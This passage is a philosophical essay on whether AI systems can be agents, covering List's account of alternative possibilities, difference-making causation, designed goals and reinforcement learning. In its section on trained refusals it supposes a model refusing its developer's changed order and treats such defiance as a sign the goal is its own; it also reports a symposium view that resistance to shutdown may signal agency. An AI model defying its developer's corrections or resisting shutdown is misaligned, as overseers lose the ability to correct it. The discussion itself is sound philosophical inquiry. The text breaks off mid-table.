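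List argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires presupposes alternatives, because such an explanation describes how an agent evaluates a set of options and takes one. If a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, investigators ask why it drove on rather than stopping, which assumes that stopping was an option. Many systems do nothing until someone prompts them, which List considers compatible with agency. He compares them with hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

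This shows at most that we assume alternatives in our explanations. A deterministic program might still have no alternatives, in which case the explanations would be useful but false.

### How one state can leave two futures open

List's reply depends on levels of description. We can describe door (c) at a micro-level, giving the value of every bit in its memory, or at a macro-level, giving what it represents and wants. Let A be the macro-state in which the program has read an unsigned order and not yet decided what to do. Two micro-states, a1 and a2, both count as A. They differ only in some detail that the macro-description leaves out, such as the exact number of milliseconds since the last order. In this example, the detail happens to affect the outcome:

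| Micro-state now | Macro-state now | Next micro-state | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | b | B: refuses |
| a2 | A | c | C: opens the door |

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2014) defines a system as deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some time also match ever after. The micro-histories a1–b and a2–c meet this condition because they differ from the start. The corresponding macro-histories, A–B and A–C, don't meet it because they begin alike and then diverge. The same system is therefore deterministic at the micro level and indeterministic at the macro level.

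The fork appears only if at least two of the micro-states that realise A lead to different macro-states. If b and c were both ways of refusing, A would leave only one future open, however many micro-states realised it.

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield reached the same formal result independently. Nobody disputes the logic, only which level matters when we ask what an agent can do. List thinks we should accept as real whatever our best theories of a subject require. Economists and psychologists explain what people do by assigning them options, and nobody can explain an election by following the voters' neurons. List adds that removing an option can change what a theory predicts even if the agent would never have taken it, which would be strange if the option were a fiction. He concludes that options are as real as beliefs, which don't appear in physics either.

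### Which state makes the difference

List and Menzies argue against Kim in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009) that being sufficient for an effect isn't the same as causing it. They use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, and its being red supervenes on its being crimson, so by Kim's principle its redness didn't cause the peck. But the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, and citing crimson as the cause wrongly suggests otherwise.

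On their account, one thing is a difference-making cause of another if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the cause were present, in this and relevantly similar situations, the effect would be present.
2. If the cause were absent, the effect would be absent.

These conditions pick out causes that are neither too specific nor too vague. Suppose a drug cures everyone who takes at least 150 milligrams and nobody who takes less, and a patient takes exactly 150 and recovers. The cause of her recovery is that she took at least 150. "Exactly 150" is too specific, because she would also have recovered on 200. "More than 50" is too vague, because patients who take 100 stay ill.

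Suppose a hundred micro-states can realise the program's intention to refuse, each of them keeps the door shut, and the program is in number 37.

| Proposed cause | With it, does the door stay shut? | Without it, does the door open? | Difference-making cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intention to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Micro-state 37 | Yes | No, since one of the other 99 would realise the intention | No |

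The refusal would still occur without micro-state 37, but the door would open if the intention were absent. The intention therefore excludes the micro-state as the cause of the refusal, which is the reverse of what Kim's principle implies.

Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Very different sequences of firings can produce the same rate. If the monkey's reach varies with the rate rather than with the exact sequence, the sequence on a given occasion is too specific to be the cause, just as crimson was.

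The argument doesn't guarantee that high-level states are causes. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, crimson would be the cause and red wouldn't. If only micro-state 37 kept the door shut, and the other 99 led the program to open it, the intention would fail the test. So we have to answer the question separately for each system, by finding out what happens when the details vary. The answer also depends on which situations we count as similar. In the table, the nearest situation without micro-state 37 is one where the program still intends to refuse. If we instead count a situation where the intention is gone too as the nearest, micro-state 37 and the intention both pass the test, and Kim's principle is still false.

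Kim could reply that by causation he meant something stronger, one event producing another, and that only the physical state produces the movement. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly, and that it can't just mean being sufficient, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant but doesn't cause it. This doesn't refute Kim, who could say that the pill produces nothing, whereas a current does drive a motor. But production is little help in understanding refusals, because the guard who stays in his chair produces nothing at the door, and neither do his neurons. If the door is shut because of him, that is because it would have opened if he had intended something else.

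This also removes the puzzle left over from Searle, who thought that a program had no effects beyond those of its circuits. The state "order pending" can make a difference that no exact voltage makes. But the same is true of the combination lock, whose bolt stays put because the code is wrong, no matter which wrong code was entered. So difference-making shows that an intention can be a cause, but it doesn't show that a machine has intentions.

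### Weather, dice and lucky guesses

A coarse description of almost any system leaves more than one outcome possible, even when the system chooses nothing, as with the weather or a die. If we know the wind and pressure only at a few hundred weather stations, both rain and sunshine tomorrow may be consistent with what we know. An ordinary description of a die shaken in a cup leaves all six faces possible, even if the exact positions of its atoms determine which one comes up.

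List accepts this, and even recommends his model as an account of how chance can exist in a deterministic world. He replies that the weather has alternative possibilities in his sense, but it has no goals, and no intentions that make the difference between rain and sunshine. This is a fair reply, but it implies that alternative possibilities by themselves have very little to do with agency. Whatever turns them into a choice has to come from the other two conditions.

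An agent also can't necessarily do something just because a future in which she does it is open. A stranger who types a random code into the lock might open it, and a description of her as an agent doesn't rule this out, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that she can open it. In a footnote, List considers a further requirement, that the agent would succeed if she tried. This would exclude the stranger, who would probably fail.

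A harder problem is that the choice may look like a fluke. Suppose that 97 of the hundred micro-states that realise A lead to refusal and three to opening the door. The program's reasons are the same in every case, so they cannot explain why it refused this time instead of opening the door. List answers by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it. He reads Luther as someone who could have recanted but wouldn't have endorsed doing so.

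This explains why a refusal can still belong to the agent when another outcome was possible. But it makes the other outcome rather unattractive, because the ability to do otherwise becomes a tendency to lapse three times in a hundred. Having two possible outcomes looks more like having a choice when the agent has a reason for each. A guard who wants to uphold the law but also wants to keep his job would have had a reason whichever way he acted. The proportion of micro-states leading to each outcome matters less than whether both outcomes would reflect something the agent cares about.

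### Whether an open alternative is one the agent can take

Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free will, will say that List has changed the subject. If the program is in a1, it will refuse. Another program in a2 would open the door, but this one isn't in a2 and can't get there. Calling both states A doesn't give it a power it lacked. *No easy compatibilism* points out that many philosophers are unwilling to deny that the past and the laws of nature are fixed, and a1 is part of the past by the time the program acts.

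List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, shares a surprising amount of the incompatibilists' view. He agrees with Steward that acting involves settling something that was open. The philosopher Karin Boxer has suggested that an agent may only need to intend or support what it does, whether or not anything else was possible, but List thinks this weakens the concept of agency. He also rejects the traditional compatibilist view that "she could have done otherwise" means only "if she had tried to, she would have succeeded". Someone with a deep obsession may be psychologically unable to try anything else, and she then lacks the ability that matters even if she would succeed if she tried.

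List's defence is that "can" is always relative to something. The linguist Angelika Kratzer noted that we may say a traveller can fly to Paris in view of the available transport, but cannot in view of the money in his account. When we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, List argues, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the whole physical history of the world, including his brain. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is also asking about the murderer's capacities as an agent.

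That is convincing as an account of what judges mean, but critics have raised several objections to the model behind it. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that the model is formally consistent but find it philosophically inadequate. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List's possibility is still only hypothetical, although List tries to offer more than the traditional "if she had tried". Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and derives from it that physical determinism makes doing otherwise impossible for agents too.

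*Compatibilist libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts can bear on what an agent is able to do. A cruder example shows why that would be a problem for List. The guard is holding the key, but it has a hairline crack that nobody has noticed, and it will snap if he turns it. An everyday description of him and his surroundings leaves it open that he unlocks the door, but he can't. List could add the crack to the description of the guard's surroundings. But if we have to add every physical detail that affects what happens, we end up with the complete micro-state, which leaves only one future. List needs a reason to include the crack but not the state of the guard's neurons.

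It is fairly natural to treat the crack differently from the neurons, because the crack would thwart the guard whatever he decided, while the neurons that realise his decision are part of how he decides. The same distinction separates a guard who is chained to his chair from one who stays there because he thinks the order unlawful. Resistance requires an alternative to complying, and this seems to be the right kind. Steward wants something different, the power to settle a matter that nothing had settled before. But if she is right that agency requires such a power, and the world is deterministic, then nobody has ever resisted anything. Her objection singles out computers only if human brains are undetermined in the right way, which physicists haven't established.

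According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aspects of agency*, Steward also thinks settling involves making the difference to which option occurs. An intention in a deterministic system can make that difference if List and Menzies are right, but it can't do so unless something earlier made a difference to the intention.

### Forks in a well-made program

List's argument may fit people better than it fits the programs he wants it to cover. He admits that free will would be in danger if psychology were deterministic, meaning that an agent's beliefs and desires, and not just its atoms, left only one action possible. Psychologists have found nothing like this in people. Upbringing and income make some behaviour more likely, but people with similar upbringings and incomes still act differently, and people sometimes act against their own preferences.

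Many programs, however, are deterministic at the higher level too. Engineers build chips so that a slightly high voltage and a slightly low one both count as a 1 and have the same consequences, which keeps most small physical differences from changing what the program does next. The searching machine at the door, for example, calculates where each action would lead and picks the one that brings the most reward. We can predict its action from its tables and its situation, except for how it breaks ties. Micro-states that realise the same tables lead to a different action only when there is a fault, such as a particle from space flipping a bit in its memory. Such a fault opens an alternative in List's sense, but it has nothing to do with choosing.

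He could say that a description of the machine as an agent should list its options and how it ranks them, without adding that it always takes the one it ranks highest. Leaving that out is reasonable when describing people, who don't always take their highest-ranked option, but here it omits a fact we know about the machine.

A large neural network has more room for alternatives. Two requests with the same meaning may differ only by a comma, and that comma may change the network's response from refusal to agreement. A description of the request's meaning and the network's goals would then leave both outcomes open. But if the comma determines the outcome, the network's goals don't, so the network fails the condition of causal control. The sensitivity to small details that gives a program alternatives therefore tends to weaken its control, and engineers who strengthen that control remove the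 alternatives.

The two conditions are compatible if they apply at different times. Before the decision, the agent's state leaves more than one action open, and after it, the intention determines what happens. Something other than a comma or a fault must still explain which intention forms.

It may be better to require less of alternatives than List does. The searching machine would have opened the door if its tables had shown that opening was better, and it would change what it does if someone gave it new information. The obsessive, however, could never try anything else, whatever she learned. A program that refuses but would comply given a good enough reason is very different from a jammed mechanism, whether or not it could have done something else with exactly the same reasons. Responsiveness to reasons is a more traditional compatibilist standard, and a deterministic program can meet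 it.

### The chess computer

List denies that a simple chess computer chooses its moves, even though it seems to fit his conditions well. It considers the moves that the rules permit, scores each by some measure of success, and makes the one with the highest score. But we can also describe it as a system whose states are board positions, with a function that determines the next position from the current one. This description leaves out goals and options, and List thinks it explains the computer's behaviour equally well. Similarly, we could describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be warmer, but he thinks we don't need to. In his view, we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent is clearly better than the alternatives. We may do so if the system is so complex that no other explanation is practicable.

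What is practicable depends on the person. A programmer may find the code of a chess computer easy to follow, while her grandfather can only make sense of the computer by asking what it is trying to do. It would be odd if the computer were an agent for him and not for her, or if it lost its free will when she published a good manual. Likewise, if neuroscientists one day had computers fast enough to predict a guard's behavior from his neurons, he would still make choices.

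List answers that the usefulness of an explanation is an indicator of agency but doesn't constitute it. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that its owner can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. Dennett, by contrast, often treated success in predicting a system from the intentional stance as all there is to having beliefs. On List's realist version, the grandfather and the programmer have different evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on either of them.

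The comparison helps with the guard, but it weakens the case against the chess computer being an agent. Many people can drive without a licence. Similarly, if needing an agential explanation is only evidence of agency, then not needing one gives us less reason to think the computer is an agent, but doesn't establish that it isn't.

The other description is also probably no simpler. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody could write out the function as a table. We would have to give a rule, and the obvious rule is that the computer moves to the position that scores best by its measure of success. List allows in a footnote that someone who needs this measure to state the rule may not have eliminated the language of choice. By contrast, the thermostat's rule, "if it is below 20 degrees, turn on the heating", is complete without mentioning a goal.

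We could rely less on the explainer by testing what the behaviour depends on. If we change the chess computer's measure of success so that it tries to lose, its moves will change throughout the game in a way that makes sense only given the new aim. Whether they do is a fact about the computer and doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. By that test, the case that the chess computer chooses its moves is stronger than List allows, though very narrow, because the computer represents nothing outside the board. It couldn't refuse to play, because the things it compares don't include the demand to play or the option of stopping.

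### What random sampling adds

Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, but in most cases the program is still deterministic. The computer starts from a number called a seed and uses a fixed rule to turn it into a series of numbers that looks random. With the same seed and the same calculations, the model will write the same reply again.

This makes sampling an unusually clear example of List's two levels. Suppose a language model controls the door and has just received an unsigned order. In state a1, the seed is 7 and the model will refuse, while in state a2, the seed is 8 and it will open the door. The order, the model's settings and everything it represents are the same in both states, so a description of the model as an agent leaves both outcomes possible.

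But a die in a cup has the same kind of fork. List argues that indeterminism alone gives an agent only luck, because agency needs forks "amongst which we can choose". If engineers replaced the seed with readings from a radioactive source, the outcome would be open even at the level of physics, but the model would have no more control over it. This sort of openness wouldn't satisfy Steward either. Beebee (2014) notes in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation* that Steward finds agency incompatible with a standard form of indeterminism as well as with determinism.

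But sampling doesn't have to destroy control. Suppose two models each receive the same unsigned order a hundred times, with a different seed each time. One refuses fifty times and opens the door fifty times. The seed makes the difference, not whatever the model represents about the missing signature. The other refuses all hundred times, but in different words, such as "I can't open the door without a signature" or "No, this order isn't signed". If it opens the door whenever the order is signed, then the missing signature makes the difference to whether it refuses. The seed only changes the wording, which people don't fully plan either when they refuse an order.

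The division isn't always clear, because each word the model draws becomes part of the text it continues. If an unlikely draw makes "Yes" the first word of the reply, the model may go on agreeing, and that one draw will have decided the outcome. Researchers can measure how often this happens by repeating the same request with many seeds.

Randomness can also serve an agent's purposes. A guard may roll a die to decide which corridor to patrol, so that nobody can predict where he will be. He can still ignore the die if he hears someone shouting for help. When a language model draws its words at random, the operator, rather than the model, has usually decided to use randomness and how much to allow.

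## Whether designed or trained goals can be a system's own

A program may refuse every unsigned order, whatever its random seed, and still be doing only what its makers arranged. It then seems natural to say that the makers are refusing through the program.

Ada Lovelace expressed an early form of this doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers, writing that it could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She knew that it might produce results nobody had worked out before, but she thought people would have to supply the method.

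Turing (1950) replied that people who do original work can't be sure it didn't grow from a seed their teachers planted. He added that machines often surprised him. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls it peculiar to turn the question of whether machines can originate anything into the question of whether they can surprise us. That criticism is fair, since Turing's number program could surprise everybody without having any goals.

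His other reply, about machines that learn, is more useful. He proposed building something like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments and partly with orders in a language. The machine would store propositions and class some as well established. When its teacher told it to do its homework, it would record that the teacher had said so. If "Everything the teacher says is true" were also classed as well established, the machine could derive the command "Do your homework now" as well established, and its construction would then make it start the homework.

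This machine obeys because it has accepted something about its teacher, and it might stop obeying if it learned that the teacher was sometimes wrong. Turing also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what happened inside the machine, so Lovelace's phrase about knowing how to order it fits rather badly. But people can give a pupil a goal without understanding how the pupil's mind stores it, as parents often do with their children.

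### Acting on someone else's behalf

Jaeger applies the objection to goals. He cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of a software agent as a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. He grants that such a program may select among tasks without direct human intervention. But people supply its instructions, objectives, data and computing environment, so he concludes that if an algorithm acts at all, it acts only for somebody else. He thinks machine learning only makes this harder to see. On his account, somebody gave even the most capable language model its task of finding correlations in text to complete phrases.

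People act on behalf of others too. A lawyer pleads for her client and the guard keeps the door shut for a ministry, and both are acting. The lawyer has her own reasons for serving the client, such as her fee or her sense of duty. Jaeger therefore has to show that a program could have no such reasons, and he relies for this on his claim that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own.

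He also treats the objective that shaped a system as if it had to be the system's goal. Natural selection shaped human beings by favouring traits that led to more descendants, but a couple who use contraception are not failing at something they are trying to do. Similarly, engineers may train a network by scoring its predictions of text, but the network, if it aims at anything, need not aim at predicting text.

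Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, agrees with Jaeger that the "intentions" of AI systems come from outside. He points out that manufacturers modify a system when it doesn't serve its purpose, as they would any other tool. But armies also retrain soldiers who don't serve the army's purpose. Rehak also worries that calling these systems agents diverts attention from the companies responsible for them. That is a good reason to be careful, but holding one party responsible doesn't have to make another less responsible. If an officer trains a soldier to shoot prisoners, both are to blame for the shootings.

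### People designed to want something

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, used a robot called PERI to make a similar objection. PERI holds a ball representing the Earth, and its program determines whether it keeps hold of the ball or drops it. Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, reports that the philosopher John Sullins replied that by Bringsjord's standard people aren't moral agents either, because culture and education give them their goals. Simon answers that nobody chooses a child's genes, whereas a programmer determines everything a robot can do. But programmers don't determine everything a trained network can do, since nobody chooses its individual connections. Choosing probably wouldn't matter either, because if parents could select genes that made their daughter love music, she would still be the one who loved it.

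Philosophers have studied people with designed goals mainly to find out whether free will is compatible with determinism. Derk Pereboom's best-known argument concerns a Professor Plum, who murders White for selfish reasons. Plum is sane, can respond to moral reasons, acts in character and approves of the desire that moves him. Pereboom gives four versions of how Plum came to kill:

1. Neuroscientists control his brain by remote control, and make him reason selfishly just before he decides.
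2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Few people would blame Plum in the first case. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

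In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of a deterministic world, and uses this to work out how to assemble a zygote, or fertilised egg, that will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. Ernie thinks carefully about what to do and controls himself well. If he is still unfree because of how his zygote came to exist, it is hard to see how other people in that world could be free, since their futures were just as settled as his, even though nobody planned their zygotes. Mele presents this as an argument that compatibilists have to answer, but doesn't claim that it succeeds.

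Some compatibilists deny that design takes away freedom. Michael McKenna suggests considering Pereboom's cases in reverse order. We ordinarily hold Plum responsible in the fourth case, so if nothing important changes from case to case, we should hold him responsible in the others too. By the same reasoning, having a designer would not make a machine with all of Plum's capacities any less responsible. Pereboom instead concludes that nobody, designed or not, deserves blame in the most basic sense. On either view, a trained system is in the same position as a person brought up to want something, provided it has the same capacities.

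Mele has also suggested a way to distinguish manipulation from upbringing. Ann is a dedicated philosopher who has reflected on her values over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but more relaxed. Their dean then has Beth brainwashed into being exactly like Ann. The brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess her new values and replaced values she already had. Mele concludes that when both women spend another evening working, Ann acts freely and Beth doesn't, even though their present states of mind are alike.

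This seems right about Beth. But an untrained network is more like a newborn baby than like Beth, since it has no values for training to replace. The baby does grow up able to question what its parents taught it, and a machine that never became able to question its training would be worse off in that respect. The problem would then be that the machine lacks this ability, whoever gave it its goals.

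These arguments are also about freedom and blame, which require more than acting for a reason. Ernie deliberates and acts on his conclusion even though Diana foresaw it. Pereboom himself accepts that people deliberate and pursue aims. The first Plum is the most doubtful case because the neuroscientists are still controlling him, and he might let White live if they stopped. In the second case, Plum would stay selfish even if they all died. A program whose operator edits each decision as the program makes it resembles the first Plum, while a trained model that still works the same way years after its developer has closed resembles the second.

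### Companies that act from their own commitments

Companies are also artificial, and people write their rules and do all their work. In *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*, Hess (2014) replies to the worry that companies are puppets of outside forces. She argues that a company can respond to reasons and act from its own "actional springs", the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's phrase for the states that lead an agent to act.

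List, in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), gives an example of how a company could form a judgement that none of its members holds. A board agrees to install a safety device if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the company can bear the cost. With three directors, the votes might be:

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable cost? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
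| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three conditions and sticks to its agreement, the company will install the device, although every director thinks it shouldn't. The directors' votes produce a judgement that none of them holds. A network's goals could come about in a similar way. Engineers choose the training method, many people write the text and others rate the answers, and the result may be an aim that none of them had.

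An aim that doesn't belong to a system's makers might not belong to the system either. Hess's account of companies helps here because it looks at how a company's commitments fit together and guide what happens. Members don't have to intend to act on these commitments, or even know they are doing so, but they must be doing something they wouldn't have done without them. Hess says a company could also have a belief that isn't its own, if someone imposed one that violated its existing commitments, and she compares this to brainwashing or hypnosis. New chief executives rarely do this, because they make changes gradually and have to take account of the commitments already in place.

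By this standard, a network's first training would be more like an upbringing than like brainwashing. But suppose the machine at the door has learned to keep out anyone without a lawful order, and engineers overwrite that goal so that the machine admits anyone who pays. The new goal would at first be foreign to the machine. This implies that the old goal was the machine's own, even though people had trained that goal into it too.

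Haji doubts that groups can be the "ultimate originators" of what they do. A machine clearly wouldn't be the ultimate originator of what it does, but people don't seem to be either. Galen Strawson argued that to be responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for the desires that led to it, for whatever caused those desires, and so on back to before she was born.

### The disappearing agent

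A desire with an unobjectionable history can still move someone without her taking any part. David Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's remarks provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over the preceding weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. A desire and a belief caused the replies, which helped bring about what he desired. But he feels that they came from his resentment and that he took no part in making them.

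The standard theory holds that a movement is an action because mental states caused it. The person then seems to be only the place where this happens. Velleman, whom Jennifer Hornsby quotes in *Agency and Alienation*, called the problem one of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". The same worry arises about the door program, in which a state that stands for a goal and another that represents the order together stop the motor.

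Harry Frankfurt argued that a person takes part in an action when she wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. An addict who wants not to want the drug is therefore a bystander when his craving moves him. Another addict may be glad of his craving, and so take part when he acts on it. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

A program could have a similar structure. Suppose it has one state favoring obedience, with a weight of 5, and another favoring legality, with a weight of 4, so it would carry out an unlawful order. A separate process monitors both states and adds 2 to the weight of legality whenever they conflict. Legality then outweighs obedience by 6 to 5, and the door stays shut. If the two states are desires at all, the separate process functions roughly as a desire about which of them should prevail.

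The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about desires should represent a person any better than the desires it is about. Someone may feel as alienated from a puritanical wish to be rid of her appetites as from the appetites themselves. The question is even easier to raise about the program, because an engineer may have typed in the number 2. Adding a third process to approve of the second would only raise the same question about the third.

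Velleman looked for a motive that we can't disown in this way, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he explained in terms of doing what makes sense to the agent. Anyone who steps back from her other motives to assess them is already acting on this desire. When it adds its strength to the motive she finds better supported, Velleman counts this as the agent herself adding her strength.

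A program with something like Velleman's motive would check which course of action its other information and goals supported and favor that one, rather than add a fixed bonus to legality. It might normally favor keeping the door shut but switch to opening it if there was a fire. It would also have to apply this check to its own rules, and keep enough of a record of itself to determine what making sense would involve. Such a program would be difficult to build, but Velleman identifies the agent's contribution by its role, and that role doesn't seem to require a brain.

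His account has a weakness even when applied to people. A person probably can't lose the desire to act for some reason or other and remain an agent, but that desire doesn't determine which motive the person acts on when several supply reasons. The desire to act for the best reasons does determine this, but people can lose it and still act. For example, a man may eat a third slice of cake knowing that he has better reasons not to.

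Hornsby thinks we should stop looking for the agent among states of mind and recognise the agent's place in the world. If she is right, we won't find the guard by examining his desires one at a time, and failing to find an agent by examining a program's states wouldn't prove that there isn't one. Hornsby could still deny that the program has a place in the world comparable to the guard's.

### A reward the agent cannot revise

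In a 2026 talk, Sripada argues that an agent built on reinforcement learning can't revise what it ultimately seeks, and so isn't responsible for what it does. Suppose its reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards, gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident or because it doesn't know which path leads where, but otherwise it will choose the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because learning means getting better at obtaining reward. Sripada then replaces cheese and grapes with bad and good deeds. An agent rewarded more for bad deeds can't knowingly and competently choose good ones, so he thinks it doesn't deserve blame.

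He considers several ways out:

- **A more complicated world:** the agent has more to choose from but the same ultimate aim.
- **Random choices:** these make the agent less predictable without giving it any other aim.
- **Learning a new reward function:** the agent needs some higher reward function to compare the candidates, and it can't revise that one.
- **A reward for doing whatever morality requires:** another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require. It could work out that deceiving people is wrong and be completely unmoved.

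Sripada also rejects the argument that agents that start with different rewards might come to share the right aims, just as people who start with different opinions may come to agree if they see enough evidence and never treat any possibility as certain or impossible. He answers that opinions correspond to what the agent learns about the value of its actions. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge opinions, and learning doesn't revise that standard.

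None of this depends on determinism, and it applies to people if they are reinforcement learners too, which he regards as an open empirical question. The fixed part of a human reward function needn't include the things people come to care about. In one of his examples, a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, becomes attached to the team through the innate rewards of watching displays of athleticism and being with his father and friends.

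Sripada's argument concerns moral responsibility, and it assumes that the agent has aims it pursues for their own sake. If he is right, the machine can't have other ultimate aims, but that doesn't make the ones it has any less its own. A guard who could never come to think that taking bribes was acceptable would still be resisting when he refused one. The limit may also be less unusual than it sounds. Velleman (1996), in *Possibility of Practical Reason*, discusses the view that a consideration can be a reason for someone only if it appeals to what she already desires or is disposed to desire. The smell of apple pie may give her a new desire, but only because she was already disposed to like pie. If this view is correct, nobody can reason her way to an aim without an existing desire or disposition to start from.

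The reward function may also not be the aim of a system that has finished training. Developers usually stop supplying rewards after training, and whatever the training produced controls the system. If the cheese was always in a yellow box during training, the system may have learned to go to yellow boxes, and it may pass a plate of cheese to reach an empty yellow box. Sripada could call this ignorance, since he counts an agent as acting knowingly only if its estimates of reward are accurate. But passing the cheese is a mistake by the trainers' standard, and the system may contain nothing that marks it as a mistake.

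### Refusals that a developer trained

Suppose a company trains a language model to decline harmful orders and puts it in charge of a jail door. An officer orders it to admit a mob that wants to kill a prisoner, and the model refuses. It can oppose the officer while doing what the company wanted, just as a guard can oppose the officer while doing what his captain taught him. But the guard may also have made the captain's lesson his own, and we need to know what it would take for the model to do so.

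The model might endorse the rule. If asked, it may say that prisoners deserve protection, but the company could have trained it to say this along with the refusal. Endorsement in Frankfurt's sense has to affect what the model does. For example, the model might notice that the mob could get in by a side door its instructions don't mention, and lock that door too. Or, if it were free to choose the rules for a second prison, it might choose the same rule. Its endorsement would still come from training, but the guard's endorsement also had a source.

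Stability under argument is another possible sign, although a jammed door is more stable than any guard. What matters is which changes make a difference. Consider two models that both refuse the original order:

| What changes | Model that reacts to the word "mob" | Model that acts to protect the prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| The officer calls the mob "visitors" | Opens the door | Keeps it shut |
| The officer claims, without evidence, that the captain approves | Keeps it shut | Keeps it shut |
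| The building catches fire, and only the people outside can save the prisoner | Keeps it shut | Opens the door |

The second model changes its behaviour to keep protecting the prisoner. Its refusal is a much better candidate for being its own, because the concern behind the refusal also guides it in situations the developer may never have considered. The model doesn't have to win every debate, however. A guard who can't answer a clever argument for taking a bribe may be right to go on refusing.

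The clearest sign that a trained goal is the model's own would be a conflict with the developer. Suppose the developer changes its mind and orders the model to let the mob in, and the model refuses because the prisoner would die. The developer's present wishes can't explain this refusal, though its earlier wishes can, since it trained the model to protect prisoners. But a girl who refuses to lie for her father because he taught her not to lie is in the same position, and we would normally say she has made the lesson her own.

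A system's goal can be its own without conflicting with its developer's, just as a guard who agrees with his captain about everything can still have his own reason for keeping the mob out. Conflict also doesn't prove that a goal is the system's own, since a model might defy its developer because of a training fault that has nothing to do with prisoners. A better test is whether the model would still protect prisoners if its developer stopped caring about them. If it wouldn't, its concern for them was probably never more than the developer's. However, a guard may sincerely believe in the chain of command and obey whatever his captain orders, and a model could be trained to defer to its developer in the same spirit. Its commitment to deferring might then be its own, but it would have no objection of its own to the mob.

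## What current AI systems show about goals, reasons and refusal

Researchers can test whether a model keeps protecting prisoners when its instructions or its developer's wishes change. These experiments can show whether a system has the features that functionalists associate with agency, such as a steady goal or a state that represents a reason and controls what the system does, but not that those features are enough for agency. Enactivists think an agent has to keep itself in existence. If they're right, a model could pass every test and still not be an agent.

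Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where philosophers and AI researchers disagreed in this way. Some participants thought that apparent resistance to being shut down might be a sign of emerging agency, while others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing desires. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Xabier Barandiaran described them as intelligence without agency. Hattiangadi's claim is at least partly open to test, because we can look inside a model for states that work as beliefs do. Barandiaran's claim is harder to test, because everyone already agrees that a language model doesn't maintain itself as a cell does, and no experiment on its behaviour will settle whether an agent must.

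Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes two approaches to the features that we can test. We can study a system's behaviour, as a field biologist studies an unfamiliar animal, and ask whether it makes sense only as action. Or we can study its internal mechanisms, as a physiologist would, and ask which of them make action possible. If we rely on behaviour, we may find too many agents, because people readily see agency even in triangles moving about a screen. We may find too few if we look only for the mechanisms we know from people. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence, and that we would withdraw a claim of agency if nothing inside the system could plausibly support it.

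### Five dimensions of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** there are states that the system seeks in many situations and tries to restore after a disturbance. At a higher level, it compares the results its options would have.
- **Autonomy:** it starts its own behaviour, without someone setting it off. At a higher level, it owes its behaviour more to learning than to its design.
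- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without a person having to carry out what it suggests.
- **Planning:** it has learned to value steps for what they make possible later, which is Butlin's criterion, and it can do this over long periods.
- **Acting for reasons:** it has beliefs that it can combine and correct, and it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung calls this dimension "intentionality".

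Dung himself counts a chess engine as minimally goal-directed and denies that a language model without tools has any efficacy. Most of the other entries below follow from applying his definitions.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Hand-written chess program | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
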